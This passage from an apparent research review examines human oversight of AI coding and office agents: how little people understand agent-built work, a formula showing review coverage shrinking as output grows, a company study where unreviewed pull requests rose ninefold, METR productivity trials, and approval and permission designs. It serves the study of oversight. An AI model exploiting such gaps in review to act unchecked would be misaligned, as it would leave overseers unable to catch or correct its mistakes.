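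The researchers scored how complete each person's work was and how well the person could explain it. The seven who understood their work best had completed 30% of it on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven who could be scored. Two designers finished everything but could explain none of it. Experts understood more than novices on average (51% compared with 22%), but three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing it.

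People who trusted the agent more at the start were more confident in the result at the end (rank correlation 0.68), but their work was no better. Novices also tended to overestimate how closely they would supervise. Seven of the twelve said they usually kept more control than the researchers saw them keep.

The scoring may explain part of the trade-off between finishing and understanding. Ma and colleagues left out questions about parts a person had not built, so people who built less had less to explain. They present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test, because the sample was small and everyone did the same task under severe time pressure. With a few more hours, some participants would probably have found the flaw.

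But reading more carefully might not have been enough. Participants also reviewed a prepared analysis without AI. More than half caught most of the mistakes visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. Such checks take longer than reading, which is a problem when an agent works quickly.

### Why review falls behind

Suppose an organisation produces N pieces of work a week, each takes h hours to check properly, and its staff have C hours for checking. The share they can check is

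s = C / (hN),

up to a maximum of 1. Ten reviewers with four hours each, who need half an hour per piece, can check 80 pieces a week. That is everything if the organisation produces 80, but only 40% if agents help it to produce 200. The share falls whenever output grows faster than reviewing time, even if both are growing. If output doubles every year and reviewing time grows by half, the share falls by a quarter each year. An organisation that checked everything at the start would check 42% after three years, and the unchecked part would be more than four times its original output.

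*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar case at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

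| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If each reviewer had kept reviewing the same number, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person would have fallen from 89% to 43%. It fell only to 68% because each reviewer handled nearly 60% more. Most of this increase was in approvals without comment, which roughly doubled per reviewer, while reviews with comments rose by only about a tenth. An approval without comment isn't always careless, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and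 have nothing to say. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

Each one probably also took longer to check properly, because the median size rose from 35 changed lines to 61. So h in the formula was growing as well as N.

Quality did not obviously drop at the company. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers caught the same mistakes. But these measures of quality miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

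It is also uncertain how much of the extra output AI caused. He, Agarwal and colleagues compare each developer's work before and after adopting AI, and estimate a gain of about 46% at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may gain less. The estimated gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in older code, and the gain in older code could be due to chance.

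People may check even less in open-source software projects, whose code anyone can inspect. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests made with AI in these projects closed without explicit review. Those from contributors who did not own the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

Human review can sometimes be reduced without making results worse. The Swedish screening trial used an AI's risk scores to decide which examinations needed a second reader, and this saved work without reducing the number of cancers found. A software company could do the same if it could predict equally well which changes were risky. Risky changes are probably harder to predict, because mammograms resemble one another much more than a general coding agent's changes do.

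### How much time developers think they save

Delegating to an agent is worthwhile only if it saves more time than supervising the agent takes, and people can badly misjudge whether it does. METR, an organisation that studies AI capabilities, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In a later update, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to Ma and colleagues' summary of the trial.

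That trial is weak evidence of how today's tools affect working speed, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error include slowdowns of up to 9%.

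METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

Suppose AI halves the time for one task in five and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 10%. But if developers keep exactly the tasks on which AI helps out of the experiment, it will show no saving. Because of this kind of selection, METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the data, tries to correct for some of the selection and estimates a speedup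 of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favour high values.

Agents also make it harder to say what "time saved" means. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so a task could take longer from start to finish but need less of their attention. Others chose different kinds of task when they had an agent. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about increases in speed and in the value of the work.

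### Limiting what an agent may do

A company can narrow a broad agent without changing the model behind it by restricting the tasks the agent accepts, removing some of its tools, or making it ask before certain actions. Such limits probably prevent some mistakes and block some useful work, but none of these studies measures how much of each they do. None gave some people an agent with full permissions and others the same agent with fewer permissions or a smaller range of tasks.

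The approval step in the plan-then-execute experiment comes closest to testing what happens when an agent keeps all its abilities but can't act alone. On average, the success rate was almost the same with approval (53%) as without it (54%). Approval could still be useful, because the experiment counted a failed alarm and a failed bank transfer equally, and people might approve a costly failure less often if their own money were involved.

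A better experiment would give three groups the same agent and the same office tasks. The first group's agent would be allowed to take any action, the second's could prepare emails and payments but not send them, and the third's would ask before every action. The researchers would then compare how much work each group finished, how much time people spent on it, and how much harm the mistakes would have done.

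Pochampally and colleagues propose permissions like those on a phone, so that an agent might always ask before sending an email but never before searching files. They have not tested this, and they warn that people who face too many settings may allow everything or forbid everything. Of the 20 students in their study, 15 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts.

The formula for review also applies to approvals, because each request is another thing to check. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, ten of them irreversible, and its user has ten minutes a day to review requests. The user has three seconds per action if the agent asks about all of them, but a minute per action if it asks only about the irreversible ones.

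However, an irreversible action may look fine when the mistake came earlier. When planning the trip to Japan, the agent chose the wrong itinerary and then booked hotels to match. A user asked to approve only the booking might see nothing wrong with it, so the preview would also have to show the itinerary and the original request.
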